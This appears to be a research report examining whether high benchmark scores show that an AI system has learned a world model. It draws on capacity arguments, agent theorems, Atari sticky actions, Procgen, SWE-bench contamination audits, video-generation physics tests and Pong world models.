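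A network's capacity can sometimes rule out memorisation. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 132,000 bits of routes on the small grid would fit into about 37,000 parameters, so a perfect score from a network with a million parameters is no evidence against stored routes. But a network with 100,000 parameters that makes every trip on the 20 by 20 grid must have compressed the routes, because they need almost 4.3 million bits and the network holds only 3.2 million, even at 32 bits per weight. It could still contain the table of next moves, which needs only 319,200 bits, or just the rule. Shortcuts are the hardest explanations to exclude by size because they need so little storage.

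Morris and colleagues then turned to real web text, where general patterns do help. Once the training set exceeded a model's capacity, unintended memorisation fell and predictions of unseen text began to improve. With the largest training sets, the models could complete training texts word for word about as often as texts they had never seen. So in this experiment, with duplicates carefully removed, the remaining exact copies were due to generalisation. But under their measure, anything the reference model also predicts counts as generalisation, so a shortcut that both models had learned would not appear as memorised.

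### Structure that a bounded learner can extract

None of these definitions limits how long a program may run. With unlimited time, the rules of chess and an exhaustive search would be enough for perfect play, so a very short program would contain everything there is to know about the game. Yet AlphaZero, a system that learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, ended up with megabytes of information in its weights. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, want to count this as something learned. They define *epiplexity* (from "epistemic complexity") as the structural information that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

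|P| + expected bits for the data given P

where |P| is the length of the program. The epiplexity is the length of this best program, and the remaining bits are the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to such a learner. A string of random digits has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that repeats 01 forever has little of either.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their quick method, which they admit is not rigorous, measures the area between the curve of the training loss (the prediction error during training) and its final level. This is the prequential calculation again. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the bits needed to specify those samples. It takes about two to ten times as long but yields an actual code for the student. The quick estimate is usually several times larger,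 though the two methods mostly rank data sets alike.

One experiment trained networks to predict the state of a cellular automaton, here a row of black and white cells, after 48 steps. At each step, a rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks soon predicted perfectly under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity (the amount of learnable structure) was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of a rule did not show how much structure there was to learn.

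In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the final state directly, while others could work through the intermediate states. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. They probably learned about moving patterns and what happens when these collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had found the short rule and had enough compute to run it. Extracting more structure therefore doesn't always give a network a more faithful model of the environment. Here the extra structure seems to have been a substitute for the environment's rule.

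Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whatever that structure describes, so ellipses and forces would both count in a description of planetary orbits. Finzi and colleagues therefore say that it does not guarantee success on any particular new task. Their chess results were encouraging, though. They trained some models on records that gave a game's moves and then the final board, and others on records that gave the final board first. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first models solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and judged which side was ahead considerably more accurately. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer representation of the board, but they infer that representation from loss curves and task scores.

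## When success at tasks does imply a world model

A high score can rule out memorisation when the test draws on many more cases than the system could store. Some recent theorems go further. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities, whatever its architecture or training. If ordinary benchmarks met the theorem's conditions, high scores on them would show that a system had learned a world model, contrary to this report's thesis.

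### A conversation from a lookup table

The best-known argument that behaviour is never enough comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because a typist can produce only finitely many strings in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that starts with it and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it picks a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on.

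Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, but he credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here, not its internal processes.

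Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass in the physical world. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits per word, speech carries about 16.7 bits per second, so there are about 2^(16.7t) different conversations of t seconds. A table with N bits of storage therefore runs out after

t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds

Shieber imagined a store the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. It could hold answers for a conversation of about 37 seconds. Making the radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds, because the length of conversation it can cover grows with the logarithm of the storage. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if the stored answers have to reach the judge, at the speed of light, before the test ends. A table one mile in radius with a terabit in every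 cubic centimetre would cover less than 6 seconds. At the same rate, an hour of talk contains 60,000 bits, which allows about 10^18,000 possible conversations.

Block's machine only had to be possible in principle, so Shieber's calculation does not refute his claim about the concept of intelligence. But the calculation matters a great deal when we treat a passed test as evidence, because it shows that no machine could pass an hour-long test in the actual world by looking up whole conversations.

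### Counting the cases

The same reasoning works for much smaller tests. Take the open 10 by 10 grid again, but now give the system a start cell and five cells to visit in order. Each of the six can be any of the 100 cells, so there are 100⁶ = 10¹² cases. Suppose that a tester draws 1,000 of them at random after training has ended, and the system gets them all right. If it failed on a share f of all cases, the chance of this result would be

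(1 − f)^1000

This is below 5% for any failure rate f above 0.003, so the tester can be 95% confident that the system can handle at least about 99.7% of a trillion cases.

A system with 10⁹ bits of storage could hold at most a billion answers, even at one bit each. That is only 0.1% of the cases, so the system cannot be a plain table. In practice it could store only about 15 million routes, because the average case takes 33 moves, or 66 bits. Larger systems need a larger test. A network with a trillion parameters might hold about 4 × 10¹² bits, by the capacity estimates of Morris and colleagues, but adding three more cells to visit would raise the number of cases to 10¹⁸.

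The tester must use fresh cases and draw them evenly from the whole set. If the developer had known the 1,000 cases in advance, storing them would have taken only 66,000 bits.

However, the argument rules out only tables of whole cases. A system could divide each case into five trips, and then even the largest of the four route-finding programs, which uses 132,000 bits to store a route for every trip, would pass. So would the rule "step towards the goal" and any shortcut that works throughout the set. To rule out compact policies and shortcuts, the tester needs more kinds of goals.

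### Good regulators and robust agents

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, such as a thermostat. Richens and colleagues argue that the proof establishes much less than the title. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes the outcomes as predictable as possible must be deterministic, meaning that it always responds to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this assignment of actions to states as a model of the system.

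But a regulator may assign the same action to every state. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom by itself, so a regulator that always did nothing would count as a model of the bowl. Such a policy contains no information about what other actions would do. John Wentworth discussed this problem in 2021.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that keep doing well when the process that generates their data changes, for example when the distribution of one of its variables shifts. It proves that if an agent's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible policy, stays below a limit under a large set of such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the process from the agent's policies alone. If the policies are optimal, the reconstruction is exact.

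For the taxi company, this suggests that drivers who find good routes under a great many combinations of closed bridges must know how the streets connect. But this condition is demanding, and a benchmark that never changes the environment cannot show that an agent meets it. Richens and colleagues therefore kept the environment fixed and varied the goals.

### The theorem

Some researchers have hoped that agents would not need world models. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from perceiving and acting without any explicit representation. Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent that pursues many different goals could work this way.

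The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities do not change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these sub-goals in order, and may have a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could have the goal of either repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

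For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the largest failure rate allowed relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The condition concerns only competence, so the agent doesn't need consistent preferences or any particular internal structure.

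Now let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the left turn that succeeds with probability 0.95, an agent with δ = 0.1 yields an estimate within about 0.03 of the truth at depth 101 and within 0.01 at depth 1,001. Long goals require so much knowledge that, at depth 1,001, even an agent with δ = 0.9 yields an estimate within about 0.03, though it may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success.

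The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p = 0.001, the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the true value. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may satisfy the bound without having learned about some unlikely transitions. These may include the failures that matter most to a developer.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose that at a busy junction a left turn gets the taxi into the side street with probability 0.7, and a tester wants to find out whether the driver knows this. The tester sets a goal that the driver can achieve in either of two ways:

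- sound the horn, then attempt the turn ten times and get into the side street at most k times;
- flash the headlights, then attempt the turn ten times and get into the side street more than k times.

The driver returns to the junction after each attempt and cannot influence how the attempts turn out. The only decision that matters is therefore the first action, and the better choice depends on p. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances for p = 0.7:

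| k | At most k successes (horn) | More than k successes (headlights) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | headlights |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | headlights |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | horn |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | horn |

The tester raises k step by step and records the value at which the driver first sounds the horn. An optimal driver switches at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7 for p. A driver who believed that p was 0.4 would switch at k = 4, where the horn has a 5% chance of success and the headlights have 95%. This driver would violate the regret bound for any δ below 0.95.

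A less competent agent's switching point gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, the driver may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts make the estimate more precise, because the typical spread in the number of successes grows only with the square root of the number of attempts. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, so ten attempts give a goal of depth 21. The tester recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

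The tester observes only the agent's first actions and needs no access to its internals. But the estimate is reliable only if the agent satisfies the regret bound. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs.

They also say that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A table of the right first actions for all these bets would also meet the conditions. Such a table would record the transition probabilities in an unusual form, so in this case memorising the answers would amount to learning the environment.

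### Immediate goals

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices reveal nothing about the value of any single transition probability if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. A driver whose only goal is to be in the side street at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to achieve that, but not whether the chance is 0.95 or 0.3. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot narrow them down.

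The choices do show that the chosen action is at least as good as the others for that goal. This is some knowledge of the environment, but not enough to simulate what would happen over several steps. A system could therefore score perfectly on a benchmark of one-step decisions without having a usable world model.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of training, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and queried them with goals of up to 600 repetitions. Increasing the repetitions from 10 to 600 reduced the average error in the recovered probabilities from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000.

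All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the regret bound and the theorem did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents whose average regret was low. This is encouraging because testers can measure average regret much more easily than worst-case regret.

However, the agents were model-based: each estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the researchers had built in, but does not test whether an agent trained without one would acquire it. The small improvement for the agents with 500 steps suggests that most of the remaining error was in the agents' models, which more questioning could not correct.

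### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The theorem also holds for agents that choose at random, if δ is below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between horn and headlights would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we could not infer p from its choices. For deterministic agents, the proof also works with much simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, with probabilities p^r and (1 − p)^s. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n for the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

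The theorem also covers environments in which the agent cannot see the full state, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that after the first action, an optimal agent can move at random, because it will eventually reach the junction and the goals set no time limit. The agent only needs to know which side of the bet is more likely to succeed. A penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

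The goals also refer to the environment's actual states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. For example, if every state looked the same, the agent would have nothing to learn.

Fully visible environments are a special case of this result, so random wandering is enough for the original bets too, and they require no navigation skill. They reveal a world model because each is a question about a transition probability, posed as a task. The theorem is therefore less surprising than the paper's title suggests, and it does not establish whether success at useful tasks would reveal as much. Richens and colleagues expect many other sets of tasks to be sufficient but have not yet identified them.

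### Agents that are good at some things

A real agent is unlikely to be competent at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent of a certain kind violates the regret bound on some goal, possibly a very long one. Small losses can add up. For example, an agent that loses 1% of its chances on each leg of a journey has about 5% of the best possible chance left after 300 legs. The proof covers deterministic agents that choose actions using only the present state and the goal, with no memory of what they have already done. It does not contradict Richens and colleagues, whose bound has to hold only for goals up to a chosen depth.

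Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success depends on that transition alone, and check the agent's choices on them. For a certified transition with δ below 1/2, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With p = 0.95, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.012. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so the original bound is tighter for very long goals. But an agent can now be certified at one junction even if it performs very badly at another. Lu and colleagues prove that, outside the certified transitions, any model constructed from the agent's behaviour must differ from the true environment to some extent.

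This approach suits many tasks because success often depends on particular steps. On the web, a task may depend on a single step, such as logging in, and an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. A certificate for the login step would be more useful than an average over the whole site. However, the algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so the tester must already know the environment. That is realistic for a simulator but much harder for the web.

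### What a benchmark would need

These theorems show that success can identify a world model under certain conditions, but ordinary benchmark scores do not meet those conditions. A benchmark usually reports an average, and an agent can average 95% while failing every task that involves one particular bridge. Benchmarks also rarely report how well the best possible agent would do. A success rate of 55% on a task is close to optimal if the best possible agent would reach 60%, but poor if it would reach 100%.

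The choice of goals matters even more. Reaching the addresses on the taxi company's list never requires drivers to weigh a likely delay on one street against a likely delay on another, so the list does not test whether they know the probabilities. To test this, the company would need goals for which the best choice depends on the probability of delay on each street in turn. It could also question the drivers directly, as the WorldTest protocol of Warrier and colleagues does with agents.

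The assumptions about the environment also exclude many practical cases. A robot that falls down the stairs and breaks cannot return to its earlier state. When a city closes a bridge, the transition probabilities change, so a driver who satisfied the regret bound beforehand has shown knowledge only of the city before the closure. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because the same transition probabilities can fit different accounts of what causes what.

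## Scoring by recall and by regularities in the test data

Ordinary benchmarks do not meet the conditions of these theorems, so testers have to use *controls* to rule out rival explanations of a high score one at a time. A control is a change to the test that should lower the score of a system that relies on one particular shortcut, such as recalling stored answers, but have little effect on the score of a system that knows the environment. A control that rules out one explanation may not rule out another.

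### Playing Atari with closed eyes

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a learning system play about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The console has no source of randomness, so every game starts in the same state and the same joystick movements always lead to the same result. A system could therefore memorise a sequence of movements that once scored well and repeat it without looking at the screen.

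*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which is designed to score by recall. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and the points that followed. It repeats the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action in search of a better one. One trial is enough to establish how many points a sequence earns, because the same actions always produce the same outcome. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games.

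Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions* as a control. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. If a memorised sequence switches actions 20 times, the chance that every switch takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A player who watches the screen can see that an action came late and adjust.

The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen image. Each had 50 million frames of play, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games:

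| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the original version, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, its scores on those games fell by about 96% and 90%, while DQN's score changed by at most 11% on any game. Both algorithms also trained with sticky actions, so the Brute could have found sequences suited to them. It failed, presumably because the same sequence now led to a different result almost every time.

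Researchers already used a weaker control: they often started each game with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30 (*First return, then explore*, 2020). This gives at most 31 opening positions, and the game is deterministic from there on, so an algorithm could store a list of actions for each. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well under this control, and that in Freeway the idle start has no effect.

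Sticky actions stop a system from succeeding by replaying a fixed list of moves, but it can still rely on other kinds of memory. In the grid example, the table of next moves had an entry for every cell, so a system that landed in the wrong cell could look up its next move. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in sets of 10 to 10,000 mazes. In one version, a coin toss decided whether each object in each training maze was good or bad, and the result stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. No general rule could predict which objects were good, so an agent could do well only by remembering the mazes. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still reached nearly the best possible score. Sticky actions and random starting positions did not reliably prevent such memorisation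 during training or reveal it during testing.

### New levels

A more direct control is to test an agent on levels it has never played, much as the taxi company kept back 100 addresses. In 2018, reinforcement learning researchers mostly trained and tested agents on the same games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun for testing on new levels. A character starts at the left edge of a level, must get past fixed and moving obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin at the right-hand end. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

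The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, with the same amount of play for each, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. These are the results for the better of their two main network designs:

| Levels in training | Training levels completed | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
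| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

A developer who saw only the middle column would choose the agent trained on 100 levels, which did worst on new levels. But even that agent completed two thirds of the new levels, so it had not merely memorised its training levels.

The number of training levels an agent needs to do as well on new levels depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. The effect of randomness also seems to vary by game. In CoinRun, unlike in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, random actions during training improved performance on new levels more than the usual remedies for overfitting did.

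*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed up to 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In one experiment, agents played a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in an Atari game, and reached each new level only by completing the one before. In most of the games they learned to complete the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when they were tested on random sequences of levels, the results showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

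An agent tested on new levels cannot score well just by memorising old ones, but it can still use any shortcut that works on every level the generator produces. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could collect it by heading right and avoiding obstacles, without recognising the coin. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) warns that agents trained on generated levels may overfit to the generator's distribution.

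The protocols from these experiments stayed in use. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, enabled sticky actions by default. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used sticky actions for its Atari tests and described training on 200 Procgen levels and testing on the full range of levels as common practice.

### Benchmark problems in the training data

Language models are trained on text and code from the public web, and many benchmarks consist of public material, so the training data may include the test problems or even their solutions. This is called *contamination*. It is harder to control for than memorisation of game levels because testers rarely know what the training data contained.

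The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on problem reports from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a report and the project's code from before the repair, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, using up to 15 turns to draw out details that its prompts had not contained. Another model checked the strongest cases for leaks in the prompts.

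For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or give details of the task description word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced one task's description and repair, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many tasks are affected. It has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

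Solving a task was sometimes a sign of recall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The parameter appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with the later software version that had introduced it.

However, recitation usually shows only that the answer was available to the model, and the model may also have been able to work it out.

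Testers can prevent a model from recalling solutions by using tasks that are newer than the model, as in the regularly updated benchmark SWE-rebench, or by keeping the tasks private, which OpenAI now favours. Both methods work only if nobody leaks the solutions, and neither removes shortcuts in the test data. A new public task also prevents recall only until developers collect their next set of training data.

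### The same code under other names

Another control keeps the old tasks and changes their appearance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the problem reports in SWE-bench Verified and renamed the files and functions. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reordered the definitions within files and rewrote some of the code near the error. The altered code behaved as before and still contained the original error.

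The researchers first checked how much the models remembered. Experts revealed each problem report piece by piece and looked for details in the models' answers that they had not yet revealed. For each model, more than 65% of the tasks gave clear evidence of prior exposure, and for more than 18% the model recalled specifics of the repair or the tests. The models then attempted the original and the altered tasks:

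| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Average actions, original | Average actions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure, which may be why its score fell the most. Most of the loss came from renaming, which by itself lowered each of the other three models' scores by 6 to 7.4 percentage points, whereas rewording the reports lowered them by 2 points at most. Chen and colleagues analysed two models' actions in detail and found that more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code rather than changing or testing it. On one task from the web framework Django, a model took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same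 repair. The models seem to have relied on familiar names to find their way around the code.

After the renaming, the models kept between 75% and 92% of their original success. Memory of the old names therefore cannot explain most of their remaining success, but a model could still remember the idea behind a repair. For example, a model that remembers that Django once needed a certain check may recognise the problem from its description and add the same check under a new name.

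The altered tasks also keep all the rules, as if the city had renamed every street without moving any. A stricter control changes a rule but keeps the kind of reasoning the task needs. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic. In base nine, 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over, so the answer is 63. The method of adding and carrying is the same, but a system that has stored the sum, or always carries at ten, will answer 62. In programming, a tester could change what a well-known function does and document the change.

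Changing a rule excludes more of the other explanations for a high score than changing names does, because it also catches models that rely on habits that work only under the usual rule. It does not exclude curriculum overfit, since a developer could train a model on thousands of sums in unusual bases. A correct answer in base nine also shows only that the model can apply a rule it has just been given, not that it has learned the rules of an environment by observing it.

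### Copying the nearest case

To detect a shortcut, a tester has to break the regularity behind it. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this with video generators in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using a simulator that drew simple coloured shapes and followed the laws of mechanics exactly. In the basic scenes, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball flew sideways and fell. A generator received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to produce the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers then compared the speed of the balls in the generated video with their speed in the simulator.

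The networks had 22 to 310 million parameters and were trained on 30,000 to 3 million videos. For the ball at constant speed, the largest network with the most data had an average error of 0.012 on new videos with sizes and speeds from the training range. This is almost perfect, because the measurement alone produces an error of 0.010 on the true videos. When sizes or speeds lay outside the range, the error rose to 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error, which was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 for a medium-sized network trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

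When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, the networks tended to turn a medium-speed ball into a slow or fast one, although no force acted on it. A network trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the first three frames. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks copied the most similar training case instead of applying a general law.

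Further experiments tested which features made a case "near". In one, all the training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. When the network was given a blue ball, it generated a video in which the ball turned into a square, and when it was given a red square, the square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. It is another example of underspecification, because every training video also fitted the rule that objects keep their shape. Comparisons between other pairs of features showed that colour had the most influence on the networks' output, followed by size, speed and shape.

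The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues chose four objects at a time from eight types, such as jars, bars and balls, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten of these for testing. When the networks had trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of the generated videos with new combinations physically implausible. This fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60, compared with 2% or 3% for familiar combinations. The number of training videos grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more data.

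A network that succeeds with new combinations cannot be recalling whole scenes, but it may have stored many small events, such as a ball hitting a bar, and joined them together. Tests outside the training range can expose this kind of recall too, but only for the quantities the tester changes. The networks also handled unseen speeds when the gap in the training data was narrow, or when training cases surrounded the new one on all sides.

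Kang and colleagues used small networks and simple shapes, so their results are weak evidence about current commercial generators. The 2026 survey *World Models* nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion about current systems. In the videos these systems generate, objects generally fall and liquids flow, but the models do not enforce physical laws as strict constraints. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also notes that a generator that shows an apple falling may have captured the physics or may just be following the text prompt. To tell the two apart, a tester would at least have to leave the fall out of the prompt.

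### A harder test or a missing model?

A system that has learned a world model may still fail an altered test because the test is flawed. Similarly, a driver who knew the map might get lost if someone swapped all the street signs overnight.

OpenAI's audits suggest that faulty tests are common. Engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct repairs. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of its tests also check so little that incomplete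 repairs pass.

Even a sound control for recall can make a task harder for every system. Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions to leave the difficulty unchanged for agents that do not exploit determinism. But *Dopamine* reports that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and its stronger successor, Rainbow, although Rainbow stayed ahead. A drop in score therefore shows recall only if it is larger than the drop for a system that relies less on recall. On Asterix, this difference was very large.

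Chen and colleagues compared tasks instead of systems. They applied the same alterations to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model was unlikely to have seen them. It solved 19 of the originals and 19 of the altered versions. This supports the explanation by memory, because the model should have solved fewer altered tasks if the alterations had simply made them harder. But the sample is small, and a loss in the same proportion as on the old tasks would have meant only four or five fewer solutions. The model also needed 8% more actions on the altered tasks, so the new names slowed it somewhat.

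An unclear test should produce errors of many kinds, but the shapes in the colour experiment always changed to match the training videos, which is much better evidence of copying than a high error rate would be. The objection is stronger for the speeds outside the training range. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that deriving precise laws from data is hard for people too, and that scientists needed centuries to arrive at Newton's. The objection is fully justified for some of their other videos, in which a ball meets a gap of almost exactly its own width. The widths differ by about one pixel, so the picture does not show clearly whether the ball fits, and a wrong prediction does not show whether the network has learned the physics.

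## Strong agents with weak world models, and the case for judging by usefulness

When an agent contains an explicit world model, a tester can examine the model on its own. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined five such agents in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* and found that the models were much worse than the agents' scores suggested, even though such agents learn to play from their models' predictions.

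### Five agents that play Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The first to reach 21 points wins, so the result (own points minus the opponent's) lies between −21 and 21. Random play averages about −20.7, and a professional human tester averages 14.6.

The agents are DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM, each from a different published project. All five learn in a loop that Richard Sutton named Dyna in the early 1990s. The agent plays the real game and records what happens, and the world model trains on the records. The policy then practises on sequences that the model generates, and the improved policy returns to the real game to collect new records. DIAMOND's model generates the next frame as pixels, and Simulus's predicts a series of codes that stand for parts of the frame. The other three predict a *latent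 state*, a list of numbers that summarises the situation and that a decoder can turn into a frame.

Lu and colleagues trained each of the five agents once, on 100,000 steps of real play, and got scores broadly in line with the published ones. They then froze the world models and let an outside policy play inside them. This policy had learned Pong in the real game, independently of the five agents. It chose an action from the current generated frame, the model generated the next frame, and this repeated for up to 512 steps.

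All five models made obvious mistakes. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's, and in STORM's it did not respond properly to the actions. In TWISTER's, the ball and paddle interacted in an impossible way. But when the agents' own policies played inside the models, the generated games looked consistent. The researchers judged the videos by eye, so this test shows what kinds of error occur but not how often.

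For a numerical test, they trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual learning procedure. The new policy then played 20 games of real Pong:

| Agent | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

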